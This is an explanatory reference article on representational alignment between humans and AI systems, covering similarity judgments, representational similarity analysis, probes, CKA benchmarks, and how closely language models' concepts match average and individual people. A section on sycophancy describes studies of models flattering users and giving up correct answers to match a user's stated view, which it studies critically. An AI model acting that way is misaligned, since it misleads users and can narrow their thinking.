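# Representational alignment between humans and AI systems and its effects on thinking

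## What it means to share a representation, and how it is measured

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems organise the same set of things in the same way. The systems may be people, brains, computer programs, or a person and a program. If two birdwatchers both find a robin more like a sparrow than a penguin, and keep agreeing over hundreds of such comparisons, their representations of birds are well aligned, even if they picture different things when they hear the words. The idea is old, and John Locke considered whether one could find out that two people see colours differently. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning now study it. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed the three fields and found researchers measuring much the same thing under different names, with a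 good deal of duplicated effort.

Representational alignment now matters in practice because people learn, write and make decisions with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer in ordinary language. A model that divides a subject into categories the way its user does might explain the subject better, but it might also repeat the user's confusions in more polished writing.

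### Representations in people and in networks

A representation is the internal state that encodes a thing in a person or model and shapes how that person or model judges, groups and uses it. In the brain, neuroscientists usually look for it in the pattern of activity across many neurons. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, picture a brain region as a space with one dimension for each neuron. Seeing a dog produces one pattern of activity, which is one point in that space, and seeing a wolf produces another. The representation is characterized by which points are close together, which form clusters and which coincide.

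An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, can be described the same way. It consists of layers of simple units, and each unit takes on a number, its activation, whenever the network processes a word or an image. The list of a layer's activations is again a point in a space.

Someone who runs a network on their own machine can read every activation for every input, but nobody can do this with a person. A brain scanner records an indirect trace of neural activity, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that such traces can distort or enhance features of the information available to the brain. Cognitive scientists therefore mostly treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from their behavior, such as which things they judge alike or how they tap back a rhythm they have just heard. Outsiders have to study a commercial language model in much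 the same way if its maker keeps its inner workings private, because they can only put questions to it.

Inferring representations from judgments is more feasible than it sounds, because for most purposes what matters is how things relate to one another. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) discusses the old puzzle of a person whose experience of red is like someone else's experience of green. The puzzle is philosophically hard, but the difference doesn't matter in practice as long as both people find red closer to purple than to green. They can still sort paint, describe a sunset and correct each other's mistakes.

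Oktar and colleagues also separate alignment from agreement, since either can occur without the other. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted nearly the same planetary positions as those who put the sun there. They would have given similar dates for an eclipse despite having quite different pictures of the heavens. Two doctors can share an understanding of a disease, including which symptoms belong together, and still disagree about whether a particular patient has it. Oktar and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, which companies train to give answers that human raters approve of. Such training reduces disagreement in a model's outputs, but it could leave the underlying organisation as different from ours as before. The mismatch would then be harder to notice, because fewer disagreements would remain to reveal it.

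### A recipe in three steps

In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths reduce measurement to three steps: inferring the shape of each system's hidden representations, choosing a metric to compare them, and repeating this across diverse domains.

The simplest way to infer a representation is to collect similarity ratings. In a colour study that Sucholutsky and Griffiths use as their example, people looked at pairs of colours and picked one of seven labels, from "completely dissimilar" to "completely similar". The language model was given the same colours as web colour codes and asked to rate the similarity of each pair between 0 and 1. It rated a pure red and a purple 0.3. The ratings for all pairs form a similarity matrix, a table of how alike a person or model finds every pair in a set. One drawback is that people use rating scales differently,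 so one person's "somewhat similar" is another's "very similar". Another is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four items to 4,950 for a hundred.

Odd-one-out choices measure similarity without a rating scale. A participant sees three things and removes the one that differs most, which marks the other two as the closest pair. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million such choices by people about images of 1,854 objects. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people keep them together, averaged over every possible third object. Since 1,854 objects form about a billion triplets, nobody can collect choices for them all. Mahner and colleagues instead fitted 68 coordinates for each object, chosen to predict the choices people did make.

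They then gave an image-recognition network the same task. The network could not press a button to answer, so they calculated its choice from its activations near the output. For any three images, they compared each pair by multiplying the two lists of activations number by number and adding up the results. This total, called a dot product, is large when both lists have large numbers in the same places. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, and the third image was the odd one out.

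The instructions participants receive affect what a similarity experiment measures. The instructions in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* let participants judge images by meaning or appearance. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* reports a stricter design, in which people judged 190 objects under separate instructions to go by appearance, by what a thing is and does, or by context. Things are always alike in some respect, so an experiment that doesn't specify which one measures both how participants organise the objects and which respect came to mind.

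The usual metric for the second step is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures alignment by correlating two systems' similarity (or dissimilarity) matrices. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it for brain data, the researcher records the activity that each item evokes, computes how far apart the patterns are for every pair of items, and correlates the resulting matrix with one from another brain, a computer model, or people's judgments. Researchers don't have to work out which neuron in one system corresponds to which unit in the other, because both matrices cover the same pairs of items.

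RSA can show weaker alignment than a direct comparison of answers. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), language models matched people's ratings of sentences more closely than they matched the similarity structure behind those ratings. Results can also differ between metrics, and the right metric depends on the purpose of the comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that both encode signals A and B. One gives 99% of its neurons to A and 1% to B, and the other does the opposite. The systems are identical when measured by how well regression predicts each one's activity from the other's, but very different under RSA, although they hold the same information.

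The third step is to repeat the measurement across domains, which guards against a lucky choice of items. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report comparisons in six sensory domains, including pitch, taste and consonant sounds. Even within one domain, the choice of items can hide differences. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture nearly always go together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur can look well aligned with people who recognise them by their outline. The difference appears only when both are shown a cat-shaped object with the texture of something else.

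A single alignment score, such as a correlation of 0.6, also doesn't show what two systems agree about. Mahner and colleagues had raters label the dimensions behind the odd-one-out choices. The dimensions behind people's choices were mostly about meaning (food, technology, the home), while the network relied far more on visual properties such as roundness or greenness.

### Four animals, two people and a model

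In a hypothetical example, a zoologist, a child and a language model each rank the six possible pairs of a whale, a shark, a dog and a goldfish by similarity, from 1 for the least similar pair to 6 for the most similar.

| Pair | Zoologist | Child | Model | Average of the two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale–shark | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Whale–dog | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Whale–goldfish | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
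| Shark–dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shark–goldfish | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog–goldfish | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The zoologist puts the whale with the dog because both are mammals. The child puts it with the shark.

Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice in RSA, compares two such columns. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For n pairs without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. With six pairs, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35. The squared differences between the zoologist and the child add up to 34, with 25 of that from the whale–dog pair, so the correlation is 0.03 and their orderings are almost unrelated. The model's squared differences from the zoologist add up to 6, for a correlation of 0.83, and those from the child add up to 16, for a correlation of 0.54.

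The model correlates at 0.96 with the average of the two people's judgments, calculated by giving tied pairs in the average the same rank and correlating the ranks directly. The average itself correlates at only 0.72 with either the zoologist or the child, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would match the zoologist less closely than this one does. Reporting only the 0.96 would therefore misleadingly suggest that the model sees animals almost exactly as people do. Average alignment (a model's match with judgments pooled over many people) and individual alignment (its match with one particular person's judgments) are separate quantities.

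Odd-one-out choices can be read off the same table, and they give a similar but coarser result. Out of whale, shark and dog, the zoologist would remove the shark, while the child and the model would remove the dog. Across the four possible triplets, the model's choices match the zoologist's on three and the child's on two, and the zoologist's match the child's on one.

Six pairs are far too few to support a conclusion, and only data from real people can show how much they differ. The child may also know that whales are mammals but have taken the question to be about appearance. In that case, the low correlation reflects two readings of the word "similar", and a clearer instruction might remove most of the disagreement.

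### Reading a property off a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives its form as Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights, and b is a constant. The result is a score for each possible answer. To test whether a model encodes the subject of a sentence, researchers train the weights on sentences whose subject is known and then try the probe on new ones. They keep the probe simple because, if a weighted sum is enough to recover the property, the model has presumably already done most of the computation needed to identify it.

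A probe shows that information is present and easy to extract, while RSA shows how the items are arranged. Kriegeskorte and Kievit cite a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger that shows the difference. In the first visual area of the cortex, the activity for each colour clustered tightly, so a classifier could tell the colours apart, but the clusters were not arranged in the order in which people perceive colours. That order appeared in a later area, V4. A classifier alone would have detected colour in both areas and missed this difference between them.

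A high probe score may also reflect the input more than the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the entire input could predict it. The probe is then judged by how much of the gap between them it recovers. Garg applied this method to four well-known probing studies. In one of them, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of the chat model Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier with no access to the model, using only short word sequences from the conversation, reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the probes can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents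 its user.

Some probes pass this test. Garg also re-examined probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, these probes scored 0.97, while the text-only classifier was at chance, so the wording could not have given the answer away. But even when a probe passes, the model may encode the property without using it.

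### Three things that "sharing" can mean

People who feel that an AI system sees things as they do could have any of three things in mind. This reference introduces the three-way division because the evidence is hard to sort without it, but the division is not an established one.

A model may organise things the way a person does. For example, without being prompted to, it may place the whale near the dog, as a zoologist does. This is representational alignment in the strict sense, which representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures. It can hold even if the model has no information about who is asking.

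Alternatively, the model may encode how the user sees things. When talking to the child, it would encode that the child groups whales with fish, while its own grouping stays zoological. An AI system's user model is what it encodes or stores about the person it is talking to. Encoding a user's view seems possible in principle. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes, trained on the activations of a small language model, that estimate how likely a belief is from a given agent's point of view. Garg's caution about wording also applies to these probes. Understanding how someone else sees things is also the difficult part of teaching for people. Oktar and colleagues mention research in which teachers tracked fairly accurately what their students knew and did not know, but were much worse at recognising their students' misconceptions.

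The model may instead adopt the user's view and tell the child that a whale is a fish. This is perspective mirroring, in which a model's answers take on the outlook it infers the user has.

Encoding a view and adopting it are easy to confuse, since both involve the user's view being somewhere in the model. *Are language models rational?* (2024) supplies a way to keep them apart. Not every representational state is a belief, even in a mind that has beliefs, because beliefs answer to a particular standard, truth. Applied to the whale: if the model encodes that the child takes it for a fish, the encoding is correct as long as the child does. If the model believes that the whale is a fish, it is wrong whatever the child thinks. (Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. For a user, it is enough to ask what the model asserts and acts on.)

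There is some evidence that a model's assumptions about what a user wants do not always determine how it answers. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers gave several versions of a language model 300 requests for advice and had each version rate its assumptions about the user before replying, such as whether the user wanted validation or an objective opinion. Earlier work had linked flattering answers to the assumption that users want validation. The version built to be antisocial made that assumption more readily than the others, but its answers were the least flattering.

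In *Building machines that learn and think with people*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give three conditions for an AI system to be a good partner in thought: it understands the user, the user understands it, and both understand the world through a shared representation tied to reality. Understanding the user includes grasping beliefs that are "possibly false". This requires a user model and a good measure of alignment, but the system does not have to adopt the false beliefs.

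### Value alignment, sycophancy and homogenisation

In writing about AI, "alignment" on its own usually refers to value alignment, which means getting a system to act in accordance with human values. A model can do this without sharing its user's concepts. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) fit a model's advice to individual users. They describe each user with a profile of basic values, pick out the values relevant to the question, and steer the answer towards those. They tested this on 152 profiles and 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, and it worked better than giving the model the whole profile. The procedure doesn't require the model to group concepts as the user does. Conversely, two people with the same concept of a family dinner can still disagree about whether to skip it for work.

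It is less clear how the two kinds of alignment depend on each other. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call representational alignment a prerequisite for value alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues, including Sucholutsky, hold that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. These positions can both be true if "values" means more than outputs. A system may do the right thing in every case tested but lack the concepts it would need to do so in a new one. In that case, Sucholutsky and Griffiths's claim is hard to check from behaviour alone.

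Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or good judgment support. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) distinguishes unwarranted praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer to match the user's position. Agreement alone does not prove sycophancy. The test in *THESIS-MoE* (2026) is to compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the user has stated no belief. If the two are the same, the user happened to share the model's view.

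A model may be reasonable to change its answer, since users often have information that a model lacks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that the fault lies in giving a user's bare assertion more weight than the evidence available at the time justifies, regardless of who turns out to be right. The researchers added false claims to factual questions and varied the source. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a claim from an apparently credible outside source far more often than the same claim from the user. It made little difference whether the model was told that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, which counts against the common idea that sycophancy is an attempt to win approval.

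The same experiments suggest that making a model less likely to adopt users' views may also make it resist valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions corrected a wrong answer, so a model that looks independent may just be stubborn. Adopting a user's view is harmful when the user has given no good grounds for it, but otherwise it can be ordinary learning.

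Homogenisation, finally, is a fall in the differences between people's words, ideas or ways of reasoning. It concerns a population, so a study of one user and one model cannot detect it. Suppose that the zoologist and the child both talk to the model until they rank the animals exactly as it does. Their correlation with each other rises from 0.03 to 1, and the zoologist no longer judges that the whale belongs most closely with the dog. If the model had instead adapted to each of them separately, it would be just as perfectly aligned with each, but the two people would differ as much as before. The correlation between person and model at the end is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring both the person and the model before and after, which few studies do.

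If an AI system organises concepts much as its user does, its explanations could be easier to follow, but the user could also lack a different view that would have exposed a mistake. A system's model of its user is as useful for flattering them as for teaching them. Experiments on these effects seldom measure representational alignment itself. Many measure something related, such as how confident people are, what words they use or how often a model agrees with them. Drawing conclusions from these measures about how a mind organises what it knows requires a further inference.

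## How closely language models' concepts match the average person's

No model can match everybody, because people don't fully match each other. The public dataset THINGS contains millions of odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. When two people judge the same three photographs from it, they pick the same odd one out only about two-thirds of the time, according to *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025). Most studies therefore measure how closely a model matches people on average.

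### Which language models come closest

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, on 128 of the THINGS objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The models range from 100 million to 42 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. An algorithm turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map, placing close together the objects that the model tended to call similar. The human map came from the odd-one-out choices of 12,340 people.

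The researchers compared the maps using Procrustes analysis, which rotates, shifts and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. A model's alignment is R² = 1 − (squared distance left over after fitting) / (total variation in the human map), so a perfect fit scores 1.

They then looked for features of a model that predict its alignment, first one at a time and then all together in a regression.

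| Ingredient | Alone | With the other ingredients held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) | Higher alignment | Higher alignment; the strongest predictor |
| Number of parameters | Higher alignment (r = 0.45) | No separate effect |
| Amount of training text | Higher alignment (r = 0.33) | No separate effect |
| Length of the activation list for each word | Higher alignment (r = 0.54) | Higher alignment |
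| Training on images as well as text | No effect | Lower alignment |

The regression's own R² is 0.78, meaning that it accounts for 78% of the variation in how closely different models align with people. This figure does not measure the alignment itself. It could have been just as high if every model had matched people badly, provided that the models' ingredients predicted how badly each one did.

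Larger models matched people better. But they also tend to have longer activation lists, and once the regression accounted for the other ingredients, parameter count did not improve the prediction. The result for images is less certain because few of the 77 models had trained on them. All these results are correlational, since nobody trained the same model with and without each ingredient. The closest evidence to an experiment comes from a few model families whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. In those families, alignment rose after training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and changed less after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

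Instruction tuning may make a model's map look more human without reorganising its concepts. The maps come from answers to questions, and a model without instruction tuning is worse at answering in the requested form, so its map could look less human simply because its answers were noisier. The researchers checked each map against answers they had held back, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

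The main results held up in a repeat of the study with 213 words for emotions. Among the objects, the models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and worse on words with several meanings.

### Ten dimensions of meaning

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) examined which aspects of meaning models get right by dividing meaning into ten dimensions: perception, motor (action), space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. Twenty native speakers of Mandarin rated 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories on every dimension. Five models rated the same words under the same instructions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

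The researchers used RSA in an unusual way here. Their matrix compares the ten dimensions rather than the 766 words, so it records, for example, whether words that score high on emotion also tend to score high on socialness. In the human matrix, space stood furthest apart from the other dimensions, while in the models' matrices it was animacy. GPT-3.5 matched people least. On most dimensions the ratings came closer to people's from the weakest model to the strongest, but on emotion and animacy there was no reliable improvement. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the researchers ranked them using outside estimates.)

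The researchers then tested the ratings against brain activity, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They recorded the brain activity of one speaker telling the eight stories, and later of 22 listeners hearing them. A listener's brain activity partly follows the speaker's, and the researchers wanted to know how much of this the words' meanings explain. They predicted the speaker's activity from the ratings of each word, then used this predicted activity to predict the listeners' activity. They counted only the improvement over what the sound of the speech could predict.

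Overall, the models' ratings predicted as well as the human ratings, and both did better than random ratings. But the predictions worked in different places and at different times, and a classifier could use these patterns to tell the results based on human ratings from those based on each model. The distance between models and people was greatest for animacy. The overlap was smallest for emotion, and stronger models did no better on it. Hong and colleagues count socialness as a third weakness.

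The paper attributes the gaps to what text leaves out, since people learn what fear or a friend is by having bodies and living among others. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Emotion was also the only dimension rated from −6 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, so some of its gap may come from how the models used the scale. The study provides stronger evidence that two sets of ratings can predict brain activity equally well and still be organised differently.

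### Colour, texture and shape

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) that language models' concepts also match people's less well on appearance. They studied models trained only to predict the next word of a text, mainly Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. After some examples, the model read a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers took the model's activations just before it answered as its representation of the concept.

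From these they calculated the model's odd-one-out choices for the THINGS objects, which matched people's choices 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement between people puts the ceiling at 67.7%, so the model's score is a little over halfway between the two. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. In a direct comparison with the human map, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape.

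Brain scans of people looking at the objects gave a similar result. The model's representations predicted activity well in later visual areas, which respond to categories such as faces and places. In the earliest visual areas, a map built from human similarity judgments explained activity that the model's representations did not. Xu and colleagues point to people blind from birth, who learn about colour mostly by inference and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's.

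The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because the people saw photographs and the model read descriptions. If a description of a cup doesn't mention that it is red, the model cannot group it with a strawberry by color. Adding images to the training did not improve the match in Studdiford and colleagues' sample.

### Why the scores depend on the measure

Both studies also scored FastText, an older and much smaller program that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Studdiford and colleagues found that it matched the human map notably well. Xu and colleagues found that it matched 43.5% of odd-one-out choices, far behind Llama 3. The studies used different sets of objects, measures and ways of getting at a model's representations, and it is hard to say which difference explains the discrepancy.

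The measure alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people and two models rate three pairs for similarity:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dog–goldfish | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Dog–chair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, so its Spearman correlation is 1, against 0.5 for model B. Pearson's correlation also takes the size of the differences into account. It is higher for model B, at 0.97 against 0.68, because model B gets the one big contrast right. Both correlations are accepted in RSA.

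In August 2025, Cheung, Dong and colleagues announced a hackathon in *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, writing that there was little consensus on which measure best identifies similarity between systems. Blue Teams looked for very different models that nonetheless align, and Red Teams looked for differences between models that ought to align.

The format returned in 2026 as a challenge at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Under the rules in the Re-Align Workshop's *The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), Blue Teams had to find the 20 most closely aligned vision models in a fixed collection, and Red Teams had to find the 1,000 images on which the models diverged most. Entries were scored with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models. It makes a table for each model of the dot products between all pairs of items, centres the tables by subtracting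 averages, and measures how closely they match, ignoring overall scale.

The winning Red Team entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, lowered average CKA across roughly 141 models to about 0.45 by using only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. A model's activations for a set of images can be written as X = M + W, where M holds the average for each image's category and W holds each image's deviation from that average. If the images show dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between categories are large and MMᵀ dominates the table of dot products. Any competent model separates dogs from cars, so every pair of models looks similar. If all the images show dogs, every row of M is the same and centring removes it. Only WWᵀ is left, which describes how a model arranges dogs relative to one another, and that arrangement differs between model designs.

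The Blue Team winners' search for the models most alike selected small convolutional networks, an older design that builds up from local patches. The team had expected it to select vision transformers, a popular design in which every part of an image can influence every other. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the selected set scored 0.76, against 0.56 for the organisers' baseline. The team attributes the similarity to small networks having too little capacity to develop in different directions. A rival entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.73 and instead attributes the similarity to models sharing a design family. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which draws on the winning entries to both tracks, concludes that CKA on mixed images mostly measures shared competence at the task.

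These comparisons were between models, but the same calculation applies when one of the two systems is a person. Because the set includes lions, banjos and cars, a language model can get much of its score just by separating animals, instruments and vehicles. Studdiford and colleagues found that scores on their measure correlated highly with CKA and RSA scores, which addresses the concern about the choice of metric better than the concern about the choice of items.

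The choice of items may well matter more than the choice of metric. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, because acoustics independently describes how vowels are arranged. They compared 27 representations of speech, from trained networks to simple acoustic features. The metrics RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, but much of this agreement came from separating trained networks from untrained ones. With the untrained and other control systems removed, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes on English vowels was only 0.64. Swapping one set of five vowels for another had a larger effect, shifting the gap between pre-trained models and simple acoustic features by 0.146 on average, when the gap itself was only 0.055.

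Even a top score on a fixed set of items does not show that a model organises things as people do. Avitan and Golan tested this with 20 vision models. Researchers often improve a network's predictions of human choices by fitting a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes its activations to match those choices as closely as possible. Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 models to the THINGS data in this way, then used each one in turn as a stand-in for people. They generated artificial choices from it, refitted all 20 models to those choices, and checked whether the model that had produced the choices predicted them best. With 4.2 million choices, it did so less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000, a more typical number, less than half the time.

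Fitting makes the models more accurate but also more alike, so the right model is harder to identify. Similarly, *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that when models are compared with each other, measures that allow less adjustment are better at telling model families apart. Procrustes analysis allows fairly little adjustment, since it can only rotate, shift and rescale, and Xu and colleagues' 52.4% involved no fitting to human choices. Brain predictions like those of Xu and of Hong do rely on fitting, but Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how serious the problem is for such predictions.

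### What the machine gains

Matching people's concepts might make a model perform better, but in 2023 the evidence was contradictory. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) offered a way to reconcile it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted that models with high or low human alignment would be good at few-shot learning, which is learning a new category from a handful of examples, and that models in between would be worst.

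The prediction comes from a communication game. Alice sees a new object and describes it to Bob through comparisons, such as "closer to the cat than to the car". Bob uses them to place the object on his own map. Let ε be the chance that a comparison is true on Alice's map and false on Bob's. Each comparison then carries C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of usable information. If the maps agree completely, C is 1. If ε is 0.1, C drops to 0.53 and Bob needs nearly twice as many comparisons. If ε is 0.5, C is 0 and the comparisons are useless. If ε is 0.9, C is 0.53 again, because Bob can reverse the comparisons if he knows that most of them are false on his map.

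Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most and least aligned with people learned better than those in between. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment. The pattern was similar in a test with natural photographs that most networks misclassify, where the five most aligned models classified 60% correctly, the five in the middle 10% and the five least aligned 31%.

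The theory explains why highly aligned models learn well from few examples better than it explains why poorly aligned ones do. For low alignment to help, a model would have to group images that people consider different and separate those they consider similar, but a poorly aligned vision model probably just organises images by something else. All the BEiT models combined very low alignment with good few-shot learning, so particular model designs may account for part of the upturn at the low-alignment end of the U.

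Later work on language models has found correlations between representations and ability, but it hasn't tested for a U-shape, which such correlations would miss. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models and found that better models organised concepts more similarly to one another. The closer a model's organisation was to that of Llama 3, the better it did on tests of language understanding and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.83). Studdiford and colleagues compared models with people instead. Alignment with people correlated with scores on all the standard tests they tried, from 0.36 for multi-step reasoning over stories to 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks. But a model can evidently become very capable without its concepts becoming more like ours. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet its concepts matched people's less closely than those of some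 open models with far lower scores.

Human-like representations are more clearly useful when a system has to learn something about people. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, simulated an assistant that learns a person's moral judgments by trial and error. People rated 50 short descriptions of actions for morality. At each of 1,000 steps, a simple learning program chose an action from a small selection and received its rating, with some noise, as a reward. The program generalised between actions using a fixed similarity matrix from a language model. After a penalty for stealing sweets, for example, it would avoid whatever the matrix listed as similar. It learned on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

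With more human-like similarity matrices, the program earned higher rewards and took fewer immoral actions while it was still learning, and it did better on the unfamiliar actions. The theory predicts that errors here grow as alignment falls, rather than following a U-shaped curve. In simulations with artificially corrupted matrices, once alignment fell below a certain point, the program would have done better to ignore similarity altogether. The benefit also depends on the task. When the researchers replaced moral ratings with the number of characters in each description, human-like similarity was no longer the best guide.

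The experiment is small, and its raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. Wynn and colleagues extended it to ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness, using the average of 20 people's ratings for each. Human-like similarity helped with all of them except how difficult an action would be, where it gave no significant advantage on unfamiliar actions. They suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult for an average person's representation to help much.

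## Whether a model can match the concepts of one particular user

People attach measurably different concepts to the same everyday words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count these concepts.

### How many concepts of a finch there are

They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each of them one target word from a set of ten animals or ten American politicians. Someone assigned "finch" saw every pair of the other nine animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one more similar to a finch. Each of the 36 pairs came up twice. People gave the same answer both times 88% of the time, so they were not guessing.

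The researchers then sorted the roughly 90 people who had judged each word into groups, using a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process. It treats people as restaurant guests who arrive one at a time and choose a table, where each table stands for one version of the concept. Before their answers are considered, newcomers are more likely to join crowded tables. With n people seated, the next one joins a table of x people with probability x/(n + 1) and opens a new table with probability 1/(n + 1). Their answers can then outweigh this preference. People at the same table should answer alike, apart from some inconsistency because people repeat their own answers only 88% of the time, so someone whose answers keep clashing with the rest of the table fits better elsewhere. The program starts with everybody at one table and repeatedly reseats people one by one until the arrangement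 settles.

The method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal word and 9 to 19 versions of each politician. Some versions are rare, so the chance that two random people share a version is more informative than these counts. That chance was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians, depending on the word. In a second experiment, another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart. The same method found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

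Marti and colleagues also report that two random people agreed on about 50% of judgments, with averages for single words from 33% to 62%. These figures can't be plain counts of matching answers, because if a share p of people picks one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% must come from another scoring method, so the 50% is hard to interpret, and the groups are better evidence of how much people differ. However, some of the differences between groups may come from different readings of the word "similar", as with the child who put the whale with the shark.

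Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They tended to guess about two-thirds, even for answers that hardly anyone else gave. A user who doesn't suspect that their concept is unusual has no reason to explain it to an AI system, so the system would have to infer it from something else.

### Simulated people

Some social scientists have proposed replacing human participants with language models, which would work only if a model could reproduce the differences between people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether ten open models could do this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. The result also matters for individual users, since a model that can organise animals in only one way cannot match a user who organises them differently.

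The models had 7 billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024. They formed five pairs. In each pair, one model was trained on preferences between answers, from people or another AI system, and the other had less of this training or none. To simulate different people, the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely words more often, or put text before the question. The text was a persona (a race, gender, home town, age and job), an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or such a sentence with its words shuffled.

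In the first task, people and models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice. The repetition matters because a population can look varied when its members don't differ at all. If everyone picks colours for "obligation" at random, two people will usually disagree, but so will one person's two answers. Murthy and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of variation:

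d = average over people of |E(within) − E(between)| / √2

Here E(within) is the perceived difference between the two colours one person gives for a word, and E(between) is the average difference between the colours different people give. If the two are equal, d is 0 and there is no sign of individual differences. If E(within) is 10 and E(between) is 30, d is about 14. Real people averaged 15.82, and no model came close. Preference-trained models scored no higher than their counterparts, except for one pair at some temperatures.

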